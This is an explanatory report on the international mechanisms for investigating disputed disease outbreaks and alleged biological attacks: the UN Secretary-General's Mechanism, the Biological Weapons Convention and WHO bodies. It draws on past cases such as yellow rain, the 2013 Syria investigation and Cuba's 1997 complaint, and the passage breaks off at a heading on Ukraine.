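# International mechanisms for investigating disputed biological events

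## What a disputed biological event is, and who may investigate one

A disputed biological event is an outbreak of disease, or a release of a pathogen or toxin, whose cause states or experts contest. One government may believe the disease arose naturally while another suspects a laboratory leak or an attack. The best-known example is COVID-19, where scientists and governments still disagree over whether the virus passed to people from animals or escaped during research. No standing international body has the power to enter a country and determine the cause. Several mechanisms under the United Nations, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the treaty that bans biological weapons can address parts of the question, but governments designed each of them for some other purpose.

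The right response to a disputed biological event depends on its origin. A virus that came through the wildlife trade calls for changes to that trade, and a laboratory leak calls for better biosafety, whereas an attack is a matter for the UN Security Council and the criminal courts. Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024) argue in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* that even an unfounded allegation can deepen mistrust between adversaries or help escalate an existing conflict, so they think it is very important to have an independent means of confirming or refuting allegations.

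### Three origins that look alike at first

In a natural spillover, a pathogen passes to people from an animal, or from soil or water, with no research involved. In an accident, a pathogen gets out of human control during research or handling, for example when a technician infects herself, a ventilation filter fails, or a manufacturer ships a vaccine batch that still contains live virus. In a deliberate release, a state, a group or an individual spreads an agent to harm people, animals or crops.

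The boundaries between types of event are not always clear. A scientist who catches a virus while sampling bats in a cave has had both a natural infection and a research accident. If a secret biological weapons plant leaks, the release is an accident, but the plant is illegal. So the origin of an outbreak (how the pathogen reached its first victims) is a separate question from whether anyone broke the law by holding the pathogen.

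Sarin, a chemical nerve agent, has no natural source, so an investigator who finds it at a site knows that someone made it. Bacteria, viruses and biological toxins, however, occur in nature, so finding one at a site does not show how it got there. People also usually fall ill days or weeks after exposure, and the first patients doctors notice may not be the first who fell ill.

Jakob and colleagues list indicators that investigators can use: cases in an odd place or season, illness in an unusual population or age group, and a pathogen that is abnormally lethal or resists the usual medicines. These indicators all rely on comparison with what is normal, which is weakest in the cases most likely to cause a dispute. A novel pathogen has no usual pattern to compare against, and if a pathogen is endemic to the region, a deliberate or accidental cluster can go unnoticed among the usual cases. A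 pathogen's dangerous properties also do not show intent. The 2014–15 Ebola epidemic in West Africa was natural, although the virus had high mortality and no specific treatment, both of which could attract someone looking for a weapon.

Genetic evidence is of limited help in establishing the cause of a disputed event. Signs of engineering suggest that a pathogen spent time in a laboratory, but researchers alter pathogens for legitimate medical reasons, and an altered strain can escape by accident. The absence of such signs does not rule out a laboratory accident or an attack, since laboratories also store wild strains, and an attacker without advanced equipment would probably use an existing pathogen.

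Laboratory analysis and epidemiology together can sometimes distinguish an attack from a natural outbreak with high confidence. This requires early patient samples, hospital files, animal tests and laboratory records. The state where the outbreak began holds most of this evidence, and it may also be the state under suspicion.

### The treaties and the health agency

The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but has no procedure for establishing whether someone has broken it. In 1987 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports from any member state that such weapons had been used. That arrangement is now the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism (UNSGM).

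The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It had 187 states parties in November 2024. The convention has no inspection body. A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

WHO, the UN's health agency, coordinates the international response to outbreaks and also looks for new ones. Its software scans thousands of public sources every day for signs of a health threat, according to allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks*.

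The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules under which states report health emergencies to WHO. They also allow WHO to ask a government to verify reports that WHO received from other sources. The most recent amendments entered into force in September 2025, according to WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. Separately from the IHR, WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) in 2021 to advise it on where new diseases come from.

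### Finding facts and naming culprits

Fact-finding establishes what happened, while attribution names the person, institution or state responsible. A team might show from samples and interviews that someone spread anthrax in a town, but not know who did it or not have permission to say.

The General Assembly gave the UNSGM the task of ascertaining the facts. It is less settled whether a mission may also attribute responsibility. Jakob and colleagues read the general mandate as allowing this, at least implicitly, but they expect the answer to depend on the request, the circumstances and the politics at the time. Either way, an investigation can produce evidence for attribution. The mechanism's guidelines, which a group of experts drafted for the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989), ask laboratories to report any findings that might identify where an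 agent came from.

When an outbreak's origin is unknown, fact-finding is hard to separate from attribution. If investigators conclude that a virus escaped during research, and only one institute in the city worked on that virus, everyone who reads this finding of fact will know which institute they mean. A government that foresees this has about as much reason to obstruct fact-finding as to obstruct attribution, so a promise that investigators will name no one may do little to reassure it.

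### Standing bodies and teams assembled when needed

A standing body has permanent staff, a budget and agreed rules of entry before an event occurs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the obvious model. It has implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, has 193 member states, and investigates alleged chemical attacks in those states.

Biology has no equivalent standing body. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) looks after the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism (UNSGM). UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* states that the mechanism is not a standing investigative body. Governments nominate experts and laboratories to a roster, and the Secretary-General draws a team from it after deciding to investigate.

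A roster of experts costs little between missions, and the Secretary-General can fit the team to the problem, which matters when the agent might be a human virus, a crop fungus or a toxin. However, the experts have other jobs, and each mission starts with a negotiation over access. The experts also do not inspect facilities between missions, so a team arrives without the knowledge of normal activity that a permanent inspectorate would have built up.

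SAGO fits neither description well. Under WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021), it meets regularly and has up to 25 unpaid members, who serve in a personal capacity. That makes it a permanent committee, but it has no inspectors or laboratories of its own.

### Why investigators need consent

Under international law, a state decides who may exercise official functions on its territory, so foreign investigators need the host government's permission to take blood samples, question doctors or copy laboratory files. A General Assembly resolution does not change this, because such resolutions do not legally bind member states.

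The experts who wrote the 1989 United Nations guidelines spent much of their time trying to identify conditions under which an on-site investigation would become obligatory, while respecting the sovereign rights of the states concerned. They endorsed the principle that any member state should admit a team when asked, but framed the whole text as recommendations. A state that refuses therefore faces political embarrassment but no automatic penalty.

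States can consent in advance by treaty, as OPCW members did when they accepted inspections. The other route is the Security Council, which can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. But any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, and they are unlikely to authorize an intrusive investigation of themselves or a close ally.

Even with full legal authority, a team would still need visas, transport, protection and somebody to show it where the patients are. Jakob and colleagues treat the host country's cooperation as a condition for any on-site mission, and they expect the host to be more reluctant when another country requested the mission.

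### Who may ask what

The table compares the mechanisms on these points. The BWC's two procedures share a row, although they differ in who decides.

| Mechanism | Question it may ask | Who can start it | Entry without consent? | May it name a culprit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSGM | Did someone use a chemical, biological or toxin weapon? | Any UN member state may report an alleged use; the Secretary-General decides | No | Only if the mandate of the particular mission allows it |
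| BWC consultation and complaint (Articles V and VI) | Consultation: is there a problem in implementing the Convention? Complaint: has a state party breached it? | Any state party; after a complaint, the Security Council decides whether to investigate | Consultation: no. Complaint: parties have promised to cooperate, but only a binding Council decision could override a refusal | Consultation: only by consensus, which includes the accused. Complaint: yes, if the Council agrees |
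| WHO verification | Is there an outbreak or other health event, and does it threaten other countries? | WHO, on reports from a government or from other sources | No | No; the task is to assess a health risk |
| SAGO | Where did a new pathogen come from, and how did it reach people? | WHO's secretariat, which asks for advice | No; members may join a WHO mission if WHO asks and the host agrees | Its terms of reference give it no such task |

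An outbreak of unknown origin does not fit any of these rows properly. The UNSGM requires an allegation of use. Under UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures*, the requesting state should give a tentative conclusion about the alleged attack and, if possible or desirable, name a possible perpetrator. A complaint under Article VI requires more. According to the text in the BWC Secretariat's *Mechanisms Available to States Parties to Investigate the Alleged Use* (2004), the complaining state must already find that another party is in breach, and should supply all possible evidence. A government that does not know what happened cannot in good faith allege use or find another party in breach.

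WHO can act without an accusation. The International Health Regulations (IHR) define disease regardless of its source, so a suspicious outbreak is within WHO's remit from the first day. But WHO verifies outbreaks to support the health response, so it asks what the disease is, how far it has spread and what help the country needs. This role does not give it a mandate to search a laboratory for evidence of wrongdoing.

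SAGO comes closest, because it studies origins and its members have considered a laboratory escape as one possibility. But it depends on material that others choose to share, and WHO decides whether to act on its advice and whether to publish its reports. According to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026), WHO still lacked information it had repeatedly requested from China about animals sold in Wuhan's markets and biosafety in the city's laboratories.

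The best-known description of this gap comes from Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington. *Closing the gap* (Kane and Yassif, 2022) places events of unknown origin at the "seam" between the UNSGM and WHO, and proposes a new UN body, the Joint Assessment Mechanism (JAM), to deal with them. Kane and Yassif advocate for that body, and the seam may be narrower than they suggest. Jakob and colleagues count an attack of unclear origin among the cases that the UNSGM could take, meaning that it could investigate when nobody knows who carried out an attack, as long as somebody alleges that there was one.

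A government could overstate its case and allege an attack in order to get an investigation. But it would be making a grave accusation on thin evidence, which would give the accused country a strong reason to refuse entry.

Accidents are the worst covered of the three origins. A leak from a laboratory doing peaceful research is not the use of a weapon, so the UNSGM has no basis to investigate, and such a leak would not normally breach the BWC. That leaves WHO and SAGO, neither of which can require a laboratory to open its freezers or records. The UNSGM has the most detailed rules for collecting evidence on the ground, but unless a state alleges an attack, it cannot be used when the dispute is between a natural spillover and a research accident, as it mainly is over COVID-19.

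## The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism: procedure and past investigations

The UNSGM is the only international procedure specifically for investigating an alleged biological attack, but no government has invoked it for one. Every investigation so far has concerned chemical weapons, though one in the early 1980s also covered toxins. Evidence of how the mechanism would handle a disputed outbreak is therefore limited to its written rules, its chemical investigations and a few exercises.

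### The legal basis

The mechanism began as a largely Western project during the Cold War. In 1980 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of chemical attacks in South-East Asia and Afghanistan, and in 1982 it extended the request to any possible violation of the Geneva Protocol. The Soviet Union and its allies voted against both resolutions, which passed by 78 votes to 17 and 86 to 19, according to Jakob and colleagues. In 1987, after Iraq had repeatedly attacked Iran with chemical weapons, the Assembly adopted Resolution 42/37C without a vote. It made the arrangement permanent and covered chemical, biological and toxin weapons.

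The Security Council backed the mechanism in August 1988 with Resolution 620, which encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate allegations promptly. The Council has no formal say in individual cases, so none of its five permanent members can veto an investigation. Jakob and colleagues think the Secretary-General would still probably consult Council members before launching a mission.

Six experts from Bulgaria, Egypt, France, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States wrote the detailed procedure, which the United Nations issued as document A/44/561 in October 1989. The General Assembly endorsed it in 1990 with Resolution 45/57C.

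These guidelines were written largely with chemical weapons in mind. Their model questionnaire for witnesses has entries for aircraft, shells, craters, the colour of any cloud and the smell in the air. A survivor of a mustard gas attack could fill in most of these, but someone who had inhaled anthrax spores a week earlier might not have noticed anything to report.

In 2007 UNODA convened two expert meetings to update the guidelines, especially on biology. The experts left the main text unchanged and rewrote the appendices. According to *Sitting on the boundary*, a journal article about the reports that these investigations produce, the experts asked for data on how a disease spreads and responds to treatment, added forensics to the list of skills, and replaced the detailed questionnaire with general advice on interviewing. The article also notes three new appendices, on planning, confidentiality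 and the final report.

The OPCW now handles most alleged chemical attacks, and the Secretary-General remains responsible only for those involving the few countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. UNODA therefore concentrates its preparations on biological events.

### From a request to a decision

An investigation starts when a member state reports a possible attack to the Secretary-General. The state does not have to be the victim. Appendix I, in UNODA's *Appendices to the Secretary General's Mechanism*, lists what the report should contain. The state should explain what first made it suspicious, for example an outbreak of a disease foreign to the region, and give a timeline of events. It should then describe:

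- the location, with coordinates, the terrain and the weather;
- how the attacker may have spread the agent, whether by bomb, sprayer, insect, food or water;
- the numbers of dead and of patients in hospital, their symptoms, and how they responded to treatment;
- any effects on animals, vegetation and crops;
- what samples exist, how the state documented them, and what the analyses found.

If the attack took place on the requesting state's territory, the state should also say what practical help it can offer, including refrigerated storage for samples, interpreters and a contact available by telephone 24 hours a day.

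The state only has to give this information as far as it is available. A government in the middle of an epidemic may have little of it, since working out who fell ill, where and when can take weeks. But the Secretary-General judges a request by whether the information is sufficient, conclusive and credible, so gaps could still lead to rejection.

The Secretary-General can seek advice on the legal, scientific and military aspects of an allegation from expert consultants, who are senior specialists appointed from government nominees. Under the guidelines, the Secretary-General should decide whether to investigate within 24 hours of receiving the report and send a team within 48 hours of deciding. If the report is ambiguous, the requesting state should clarify it within 24 to 36 hours, so the decision is likely to miss the 24-hour target. However, the guidelines qualify the deadlines for deciding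 and for sending a team with "if possible" and set no penalty for missing them.

The guidelines give only a few reasons for not sending a team to the site: the information remains too uncertain even after clarification, too much time has passed to establish the facts objectively, or the Secretary-General cannot secure safe access. Delay is a particular concern with disease, because doctors may have to rule out ordinary explanations before anyone suspects an attack.

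If the host country refuses entry, the Secretary-General should find out whether a neighbouring country would admit the team and whether useful evidence might exist there, for instance among refugees. If that fails, the Secretary-General can still evaluate the requesting state's information and any samples it sent, but must acknowledge that nobody could verify them. The case then stays open, since access may become possible later.

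### The team and its work on the ground

Once the Secretary-General has decided to investigate, the UN and the host country negotiate terms for security, transport and the movement of samples, which they settle in an exchange of letters. Under the guidelines, the host should let the team's equipment and samples cross the border without customs inspection, allow the team to interview anyone it considers necessary, and give it access to patients and their medical files. In return, the host may have duplicates of the samples and may send an observer, provided that person does not delay or disrupt the work.

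The Secretary-General selects a core team from the roster. Its members have the legal immunities of UN experts on mission, and they need the Secretary-General's permission to reveal what they learn before the final report appears. Governments nominate the people on the roster, which raises questions about independence.

The team plans its sampling and interviews before it leaves, and revises the plans with local officials on arrival. At the site it records the exact coordinates to show that it went to the right place. Investigators examine patients, talk to the doctors who treated them and may carry out autopsies. In interviews they should avoid leading questions and let witnesses describe what they saw, heard or felt. The 2007 appendices also advise asking witnesses to sketch a map of the area.

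The rules on samples are the most exact part of the procedure. Samples carry the most weight when team members collect them and keep them in their custody throughout. Where possible, the team also collects a control for each sample, such as soil from an uncontaminated field nearby or blood from someone who was not exposed. The team codes the samples by number and divides them into three sets. The laboratories should not be able to tell which samples are controls, so a report of the agent in uncontaminated soil shows that the laboratory made a mistake.

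The sample sets go to three laboratories. Two start work at once, and the third analyses its set only if the first two disagree or reach no clear result, or if other circumstances require it. The Secretary-General is supposed to test the laboratories beforehand by comparing their performance on trial samples. Under the 2007 appendices, field tests may be enough to identify a chemical, but laboratories have to confirm any biological result.

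In a disease outbreak, the most useful samples may be ones that local hospitals took before the team arrived. Under the 2007 appendices, investigators should look for such samples and decide whether to accept the existing analysis, repeat the test or take new samples. This is sensible given how outbreaks work, but it means relying on samples whose collection and handling the team did not witness, which the accused side could challenge in a dispute.

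The final report should describe how the team worked, present its data and say how far the evidence supports the allegation, possibly with an estimate of probability. Members who disagree with the majority can record their own opinions. There is no fixed deadline, but the team should finish the report as early as possible. Since 2007, teams have been advised to write a main part that diplomats can follow and to put the laboratory results, interview records and custody records in technical appendices. *Sitting on the boundary* argues that rostered experts need training in this kind of writing, because governments will use the report to decide what to believe about the allegation.

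### Yellow rain, 1981–82

The first inquiry was also the closest to biology. In 1981 the United States accused Laotian and Vietnamese forces of attacking the Hmong, a people of the Laotian highlands, with chemical and toxin weapons. It made related accusations against Vietnamese forces in Cambodia and Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Refugees described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain and made people ill. American officials said samples contained trichothecene mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi.

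The Secretary-General appointed a group of experts, but none of the accused governments would cooperate, so the group never reached the sites of the alleged attacks. It worked largely from interviews with refugees in neighbouring countries. In its final 1982 report, the group wrote that there were signs of some toxic chemical in certain cases, but that it could not say definitively whether anyone had used chemical weapons.

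The biologist Matthew Meselson and other scientists outside government then found a different explanation. The yellow spots that refugees had brought out on leaves and stones consisted largely of pollen with its contents digested away, which matched the faeces of wild honeybees. These bees sometimes leave their nests in large numbers and defecate in flight, and in 1984 members of the group were caught in such a shower in Thailand. Other laboratories, including those of the US Army and the British government, failed to find the mycotoxins in most or all of the samples they tested.

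Bee faeces explain the yellow spots well but not every illness that refugees reported, and the United States has never formally withdrawn the accusation. But the case for a toxin attack depended heavily on the spots and the mycotoxin results, and neither proved to be reliable evidence. Jakob and colleagues describe the UN inquiry as inconclusive and cite the independent experts' view that the cause was probably natural.

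If the UN experts had entered Laos in 1981, they could have collected fresh spots, looked for bees' nests and taken blood from people who had just fallen ill. Samples from refugees had been passed from person to person for weeks. Investigators would probably be in the same position today if a state accused of using biological weapons refused to cooperate.

### Iran, Mozambique and Azerbaijan

Iran, by contrast, reported Iraqi chemical attacks and wanted investigators to come. Several UN teams visited between 1984 and 1988 and found unequivocally that chemical weapons had been used against Iran many times. The first team, in March 1984, identified mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun.

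Both superpowers at first opposed the missions. According to Jakob and colleagues, the Soviet Union thought the Security Council should handle such investigations, while the United States hoped Iraq would win the war and was prepared to overlook Iraq's actions. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent teams anyway, which he might not have been able to do if the procedure had required Council approval.

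Iraq kept using chemical weapons until 1988 despite the finding, although Western governments and the Security Council eventually named it as the perpetrator. The investigations made the attacks much harder to deny, but it was up to other governments to punish Iraq, and for years they chose not to.

Two smaller cases followed in 1992. The government of Mozambique accused the rebel movement RENAMO of a chemical attack, and a UN team could not confirm that one had taken place. After Azerbaijan accused Armenia of using chemical weapons, Armenia itself asked for an investigation, and the team found no evidence that it had used them. Armenia's request shows that a government that believes it is innocent can use the mechanism to seek an independent finding. This may be one of the mechanism's more useful functions for biological allegations, which are easy to make and hard to disprove.

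### Syria, 2013

The mechanism then went unused for two decades, until the civil war in Syria. In March 2013 the Syrian government asked for an investigation of an attack at Khan Al Asal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. France, Britain and the United States reported other attacks and suspected the government. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced an investigation on 21 March and chose the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström to lead it. WHO and the OPCW provided experts and support.

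The team took five months to get into the country, compared with the 48 hours set out in the guidelines. Syria wanted the team to look only at Khan Al Asal, while the United Nations also wanted access to the other sites. The team reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a group of suburbs a few kilometres from the team's hotel.

The UN team was already in Syria, but it still needed several days of negotiation and a local ceasefire to cross the front line. On 26 August, five days after the attack, it visited Moadamiyah in western Ghouta after a sniper fired on its convoy. On 28 and 29 August it visited two suburbs in eastern Ghouta. The quick response was largely luck, because there would have been no team in Syria if the attack had come in June.

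The inspectors investigating the Ghouta attack interviewed more than 50 survivors and medical workers, and collected 30 soil and other environmental samples, as well as blood, urine and hair. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Security Council that 85 per cent of the blood samples had tested positive for sarin. The United Nations (2013) published the report on 16 September, 26 days after the attack.

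The main evidence was consistent. EA WorldView's *The Conclusions of the Final Report of the UN Mission* reproduces the team's findings. The team found sarin in surface-to-surface rockets that could carry a chemical payload, and examined the surroundings of the impact sites in the area where people had fallen ill. After laboratories confirmed the sarin, the only serious question left was who had fired the rockets.

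The mission's mandate did not allow it to answer that question. But its report gave the direction some of the rockets had come from, and Human Rights Watch and *The New York Times* used those bearings to trace the rockets to a Syrian military base. Other analysts objected that one type of rocket could not have flown that far.

The team returned to Syria from 25 to 29 September, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly* (2013), and its final report covered seven alleged attacks. The Secretary-General sent the report to the Assembly and the Council on 13 December 2013 (United Nations, *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General*, 2013).

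Accounts differ on how many attacks the team confirmed. Jakob and colleagues count four confirmed and three inconclusive, while IELR Blog's *UN Commission Issues Report Confirming Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (2013) lists five places: Ghouta, Khan Al Asal, Jobar, Saraqueb and Ashrafiah Sahnaya. The disagreement probably comes from the wording of the findings, which expressed different degrees of certainty. As New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.N. Report Confirms Chemical Weapons Were Used In Syria* (2013) noted, the inspectors had "clear and convincing evidence" for Ghouta but only "credible information" for Khan Al Asal, and elsewhere they called use probable or could not decide.

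Access explains much of that difference. The inspectors visited Ghouta within days of the attack and took their own samples. The attack at Khan Al Asal had happened five months earlier, and they never examined the site. Because they also had no samples from it with an unbroken chain of custody, the same team, applying the same standards, could conclude much less about that attack.

UNODA ran a review afterwards. The summary in UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* (2015) calls the mechanism effective, impartial and objective, though UNODA is itself responsible for the mechanism. The recommendations covered activating the mechanism, keeping the mission unified, building partnerships, and sharing information and training (UNODA, 2015). The review also stressed that a mission depends heavily on the host country's willingness to cooperate. The United Nations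 afterwards set up an internal task force so that its legal, security, humanitarian and logistics departments would know their roles before the next request. It has also signed cooperation agreements with WHO, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the OPCW.

### Naming the attacker: the Joint Investigative Mechanism

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the autumn of 2013, and responsibility for later allegations passed to the OPCW. Its Fact-Finding Mission could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon but, like Sellström's team, could not say who. Attacks continued, mostly with chlorine.

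On 7 August 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify, as far as feasible, the people, groups or governments behind chemical attacks in Syria. It could take up a case only after the OPCW had found that an attack had happened or probably had.

A three-member panel led the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, with political and planning staff in New York and investigators in The Hague. The Mechanism's *First report* (2016) states that the panel had to write its own methods because it had no precedent to follow, whereas the UNSGM had its guidelines. The panel adopted three grades of evidence (overwhelming, substantial and sufficient) and decided to make no finding on less than sufficient evidence. It could ask governments about flights, troop positions and military equipment, information that a team testing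 only for sarin would not need. As the Mechanism was not a court, it could not convict anyone, but those it identified could be given a chance to respond.

By late 2017 the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism had held the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April of that year. It blamed the Islamic State group for two mustard gas attacks.

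The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism ended because Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, blocked the Security Council from renewing its mandate. Al-Bab's *Syria and chemical weapons* dates Russia's first veto of a renewal to 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun findings came out. Russia argued that the Council should see the findings before it voted, but rejected them when they appeared, partly because the investigators had not visited the town. It vetoed two more drafts in November, and the mandate lapsed.

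Russia's complaint about the missing site visit had some basis, since investigators who do not visit a site have to rely on samples and images from other people. But the vetoes closed the only international body with a mandate to name those responsible for the attacks. In 2018 the members of the OPCW voted to give that organisation the power to attribute attacks, which put this power beyond the reach of a veto. There is no equivalent organisation for biological weapons that could take on this role. If a UNSGM mission confirmed a biological attack but had no mandate to say who was behind it, governments would have to negotiate a new body or draw their own conclusions.

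### How ready the mechanism is for a disease

*Sitting on the boundary* counts thirteen uses of the mechanism, all chemical except one inquiry into mycotoxins. Jakob and colleagues list six, probably because they group the investigations by conflict. Mycotoxins cannot spread from person to person, so no team has yet had to determine whether an epidemic was deliberate.

Instead, the Mechanism has a list of people who might investigate. The table compares Jakob and colleagues' figures for November 2024 with those in UNODA's *Newsletter for Nominated Experts and Analytical Laboratories* (January 2026).

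| Category | Task | November 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified experts | Go to the site, interview people and take samples | 637 | 660 |
| Expert consultants | Advise the Secretary-General on the request and the mission | 129 | 131 |
| Analytical laboratories | Test the samples | 92 | 97 |

These totals are large for a mission that might need a few dozen people, but the experts and laboratories are unevenly spread across regions. As of November 2024, countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group had supplied 250 of the experts and 47 of the laboratories, while Latin America and the Caribbean had supplied 47 experts and one laboratory. UNODA plans workshops in the underrepresented regions, partly because an accused government outside the West could more easily dismiss a report from a mostly Western team.

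Experts on the roster are also not necessarily ready to travel. In the second half of 2025 UNODA held a refresher course for experts, most of whom had done their basic training more than five years earlier. It also helped run courses on field safety (12 experts), managing a biological crime scene (15), and sampling and shipping infectious material (15). Those three courses had 42 places in total, for a roster of 660. The courses look well chosen. The one on crime scenes, for example, ended with participants spending a day collecting evidence at two mock sites in protective equipment. But people leave the roster and skills fade, and Jakob and colleagues judged in 2024 that the need for training was far from met.

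UNODA contacts everyone on the roster once a year to check who responds and who could deploy. Governments can request the results for their own nominees. The newsletter does not give an overall response rate, which would be a better measure of readiness than the number of people on the roster.

The laboratories have had more systematic practice. Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, runs RefBio, a project that sends test samples to laboratories and compares their results. It planned to ship toxins in June 2026, and bacteria and viruses in November. Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland has hosted yearly workshops since 2015. One result is a reference database of pathogen genomes for investigators to compare their samples against. In September 2025, another workshop produced a handbook on what a mission and its laboratories should expect from each other.

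Some of this preparation is as much about convincing others as about the science. Participants at Spiez warned that outsiders would find it hard to see how an automated "black box" test had produced its result, even if the test was accurate. When a laboratory's finding could lead to sanctions or war, an older method that critics can check may be better.

Germany has also organised two full rehearsals. The first, in 2014, tested the use of small national teams that had already worked together, each with its own task. The organisers found this approach unworkable and dropped it. The second, held in stages in 2020 and 2022, simulated a biological attack, and the head of mission formed groups from whoever was available. It showed that the procedure can work but that the roster needed more people skilled in interviewing, communication and media analysis. A rehearsal in Berlin with a cooperative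 host cannot show how a team would manage if officials withheld hospital records, but a workshop in Vienna in December 2025 examined what such missions would require.

The Mechanism's most immediate weakness is funding. Five UNODA staff signed the newsletter, one of them in a new senior post funded by a Canadian grant. Canada and Britain paid for most of that half-year's courses, and the US State Department supported several of the workshops. UNODA warned that funding for 2026 had become less predictable because donors were short of money, and that it might have to cut activities.

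### The argument over its future

In an undated statement that mentions events of 2009, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the mechanism as a product of the Iran–Iraq war that cannot meet the demands of the new situation. The ministry says that any update should take broad account of member states' opinions. China wants the mechanism to cover only alleged use by sovereign states, and does not want it to replace, weaken or duplicate existing multilateral means of verification. It also wants investigations to be as unintrusive as possible and to protect the interests of the state under investigation.

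China's condition limiting the mechanism to states would change the mechanism most. The 1987 resolution contains no such limit, and the inquiry in Mozambique concerned a rebel movement. Under this condition, the Secretary-General could not investigate a suspected terrorist attack, and a government could try to block a request by blaming a group that it claimed not to control. The demand for unintrusive inspections would change less, because the 1989 guidelines already call for the least intrusive manner possible. There is currently no biological inspectorate whose work the mechanism could duplicate.

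China has participated in the mechanism. It joined the consensus on the 2007 appendices and nominated experts and a laboratory, and UNODA thanked it for its support in its 2026 newsletter. China seems to accept the mechanism as long as it stays narrow and respects the host country's interests.

Russia has pushed harder for changes. In 2020 it proposed a General Assembly resolution to have the guidelines reviewed, arguing that biology had changed a great deal since the 1980s. One paragraph of the draft also said that states should deal with allegations of biological weapons use only within the framework of the BWC, which would have let permanent members of the Security Council block an investigation. The draft failed, with 31 votes for, 67 against and 63 abstentions. Iran voted for the draft as a whole but against that paragraph, because it regards the Council as dominated by Western states.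 Russia proposed the resolution again without the paragraph in 2021 and 2022 and lost both times, although more countries abstained than voted against.

Russia has a point about the age of the main text, which predates modern genome sequencing. But its opponents answer that the text is general enough to accommodate new methods, that experts have already updated the appendices, and that the Secretary-General can start another revision without a resolution. They also fear, with good reason after the 2020 draft, that reopening the guidelines would give governments a chance to weaken them.

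Jakob and colleagues make the fullest case for keeping the mechanism as it is and funding it properly. It already exists, every UN member can use it, and the Secretary-General can act while the Security Council is deadlocked. A new treaty with its own inspectors would be stronger, but they doubt that states could agree on one now. They also think the prospect of an investigation might deter some attacks, but this is hard to test because no biological case is on record.

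The case for the mechanism is most convincing when a country wants the investigators to come, as Iran did in 1984 and Armenia did when it asked to be cleared. It is weaker when a country does not want them, since the mechanism's freedom from a Security Council veto did not help experts enter Laos or get Sellström's team into Syria any sooner.

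## Complaints and investigations under the Biological Weapons Convention

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), almost every government has promised to help settle doubts about its own conduct. In half a century, the parties have held two formal consultations about a suspected breach and lodged one complaint with the Security Council, none of which led to an inspection. Negotiators came close to creating an inspectorate in 2001, and in 2026 they are discussing whether to try again.

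### What Articles V and VI oblige a state to do

Article V obliges parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems with the Convention's aims or application. Two governments can do this privately. Under an understanding reached in 1986 at one of the Convention's five-yearly Review Conferences, any party can also request a formal meeting of all parties. The next Review Conference, in 1991, added that the Convention's three depositary governments (Britain, Russia and the United States) must convene the meeting within 60 days. The accused state has to engage with the questions, but it does not have to open a laboratory or hand over a sample.

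Under Article VI, every party undertakes to cooperate with any investigation that the Security Council starts after a complaint, but the Council is not obliged to start one. The 1991 Review Conference only invited the Council to consider any complaint immediately.

The article also does not specify who would investigate. The BWC Secretariat infers from later Review Conference texts that the Council could pass a complaint to the Secretary-General for investigation under the UNSGM. That would work for an alleged attack, but it is less clear what would happen with a complaint about a secret weapons programme, since the UNSGM covers only the use of weapons.

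### Cuba's complaint against the United States, 1997

On 21 October 1996 a crop-dusting aircraft operated by the US State Department crossed Cuba on its way to Colombia. The crew of a Cuban airliner reported that the crop duster released a greyish mist over the province of Matanzas. Eight weeks later potato growers in Matanzas found *Thrips palmi*, a sap-sucking insect that attacks many crops and that Cuba said it had never recorded before. Cuba accused the United States of spreading the insect. The US government replied that its pilot had seen the airliner and released smoke to show his position.

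Cuba asked for a formal consultative meeting, and the parties met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997 under a British chairman, Ian Soutar. Cuba and the United States presented their cases, and the other parties could then comment in writing. Most that did saw no link between the US flight and the insects, which had already spread to other Caribbean islands and could have reached Cuba without help. In December Soutar reported that the technical complexity of the subject and the time that had passed made a definitive conclusion impossible.

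This case is the closest the BWC has come to handling a disputed biological event, because the infestation was real and had both an innocent and a hostile explanation. The procedure ran on time, and most parties seem to have thought it fair. But no independent investigator examined the aircraft or mapped where in Matanzas the insects were densest, so the parties were judging two governments' accounts of the evidence, and by August 1997 the flight was ten months in the past.

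### Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine, 2022

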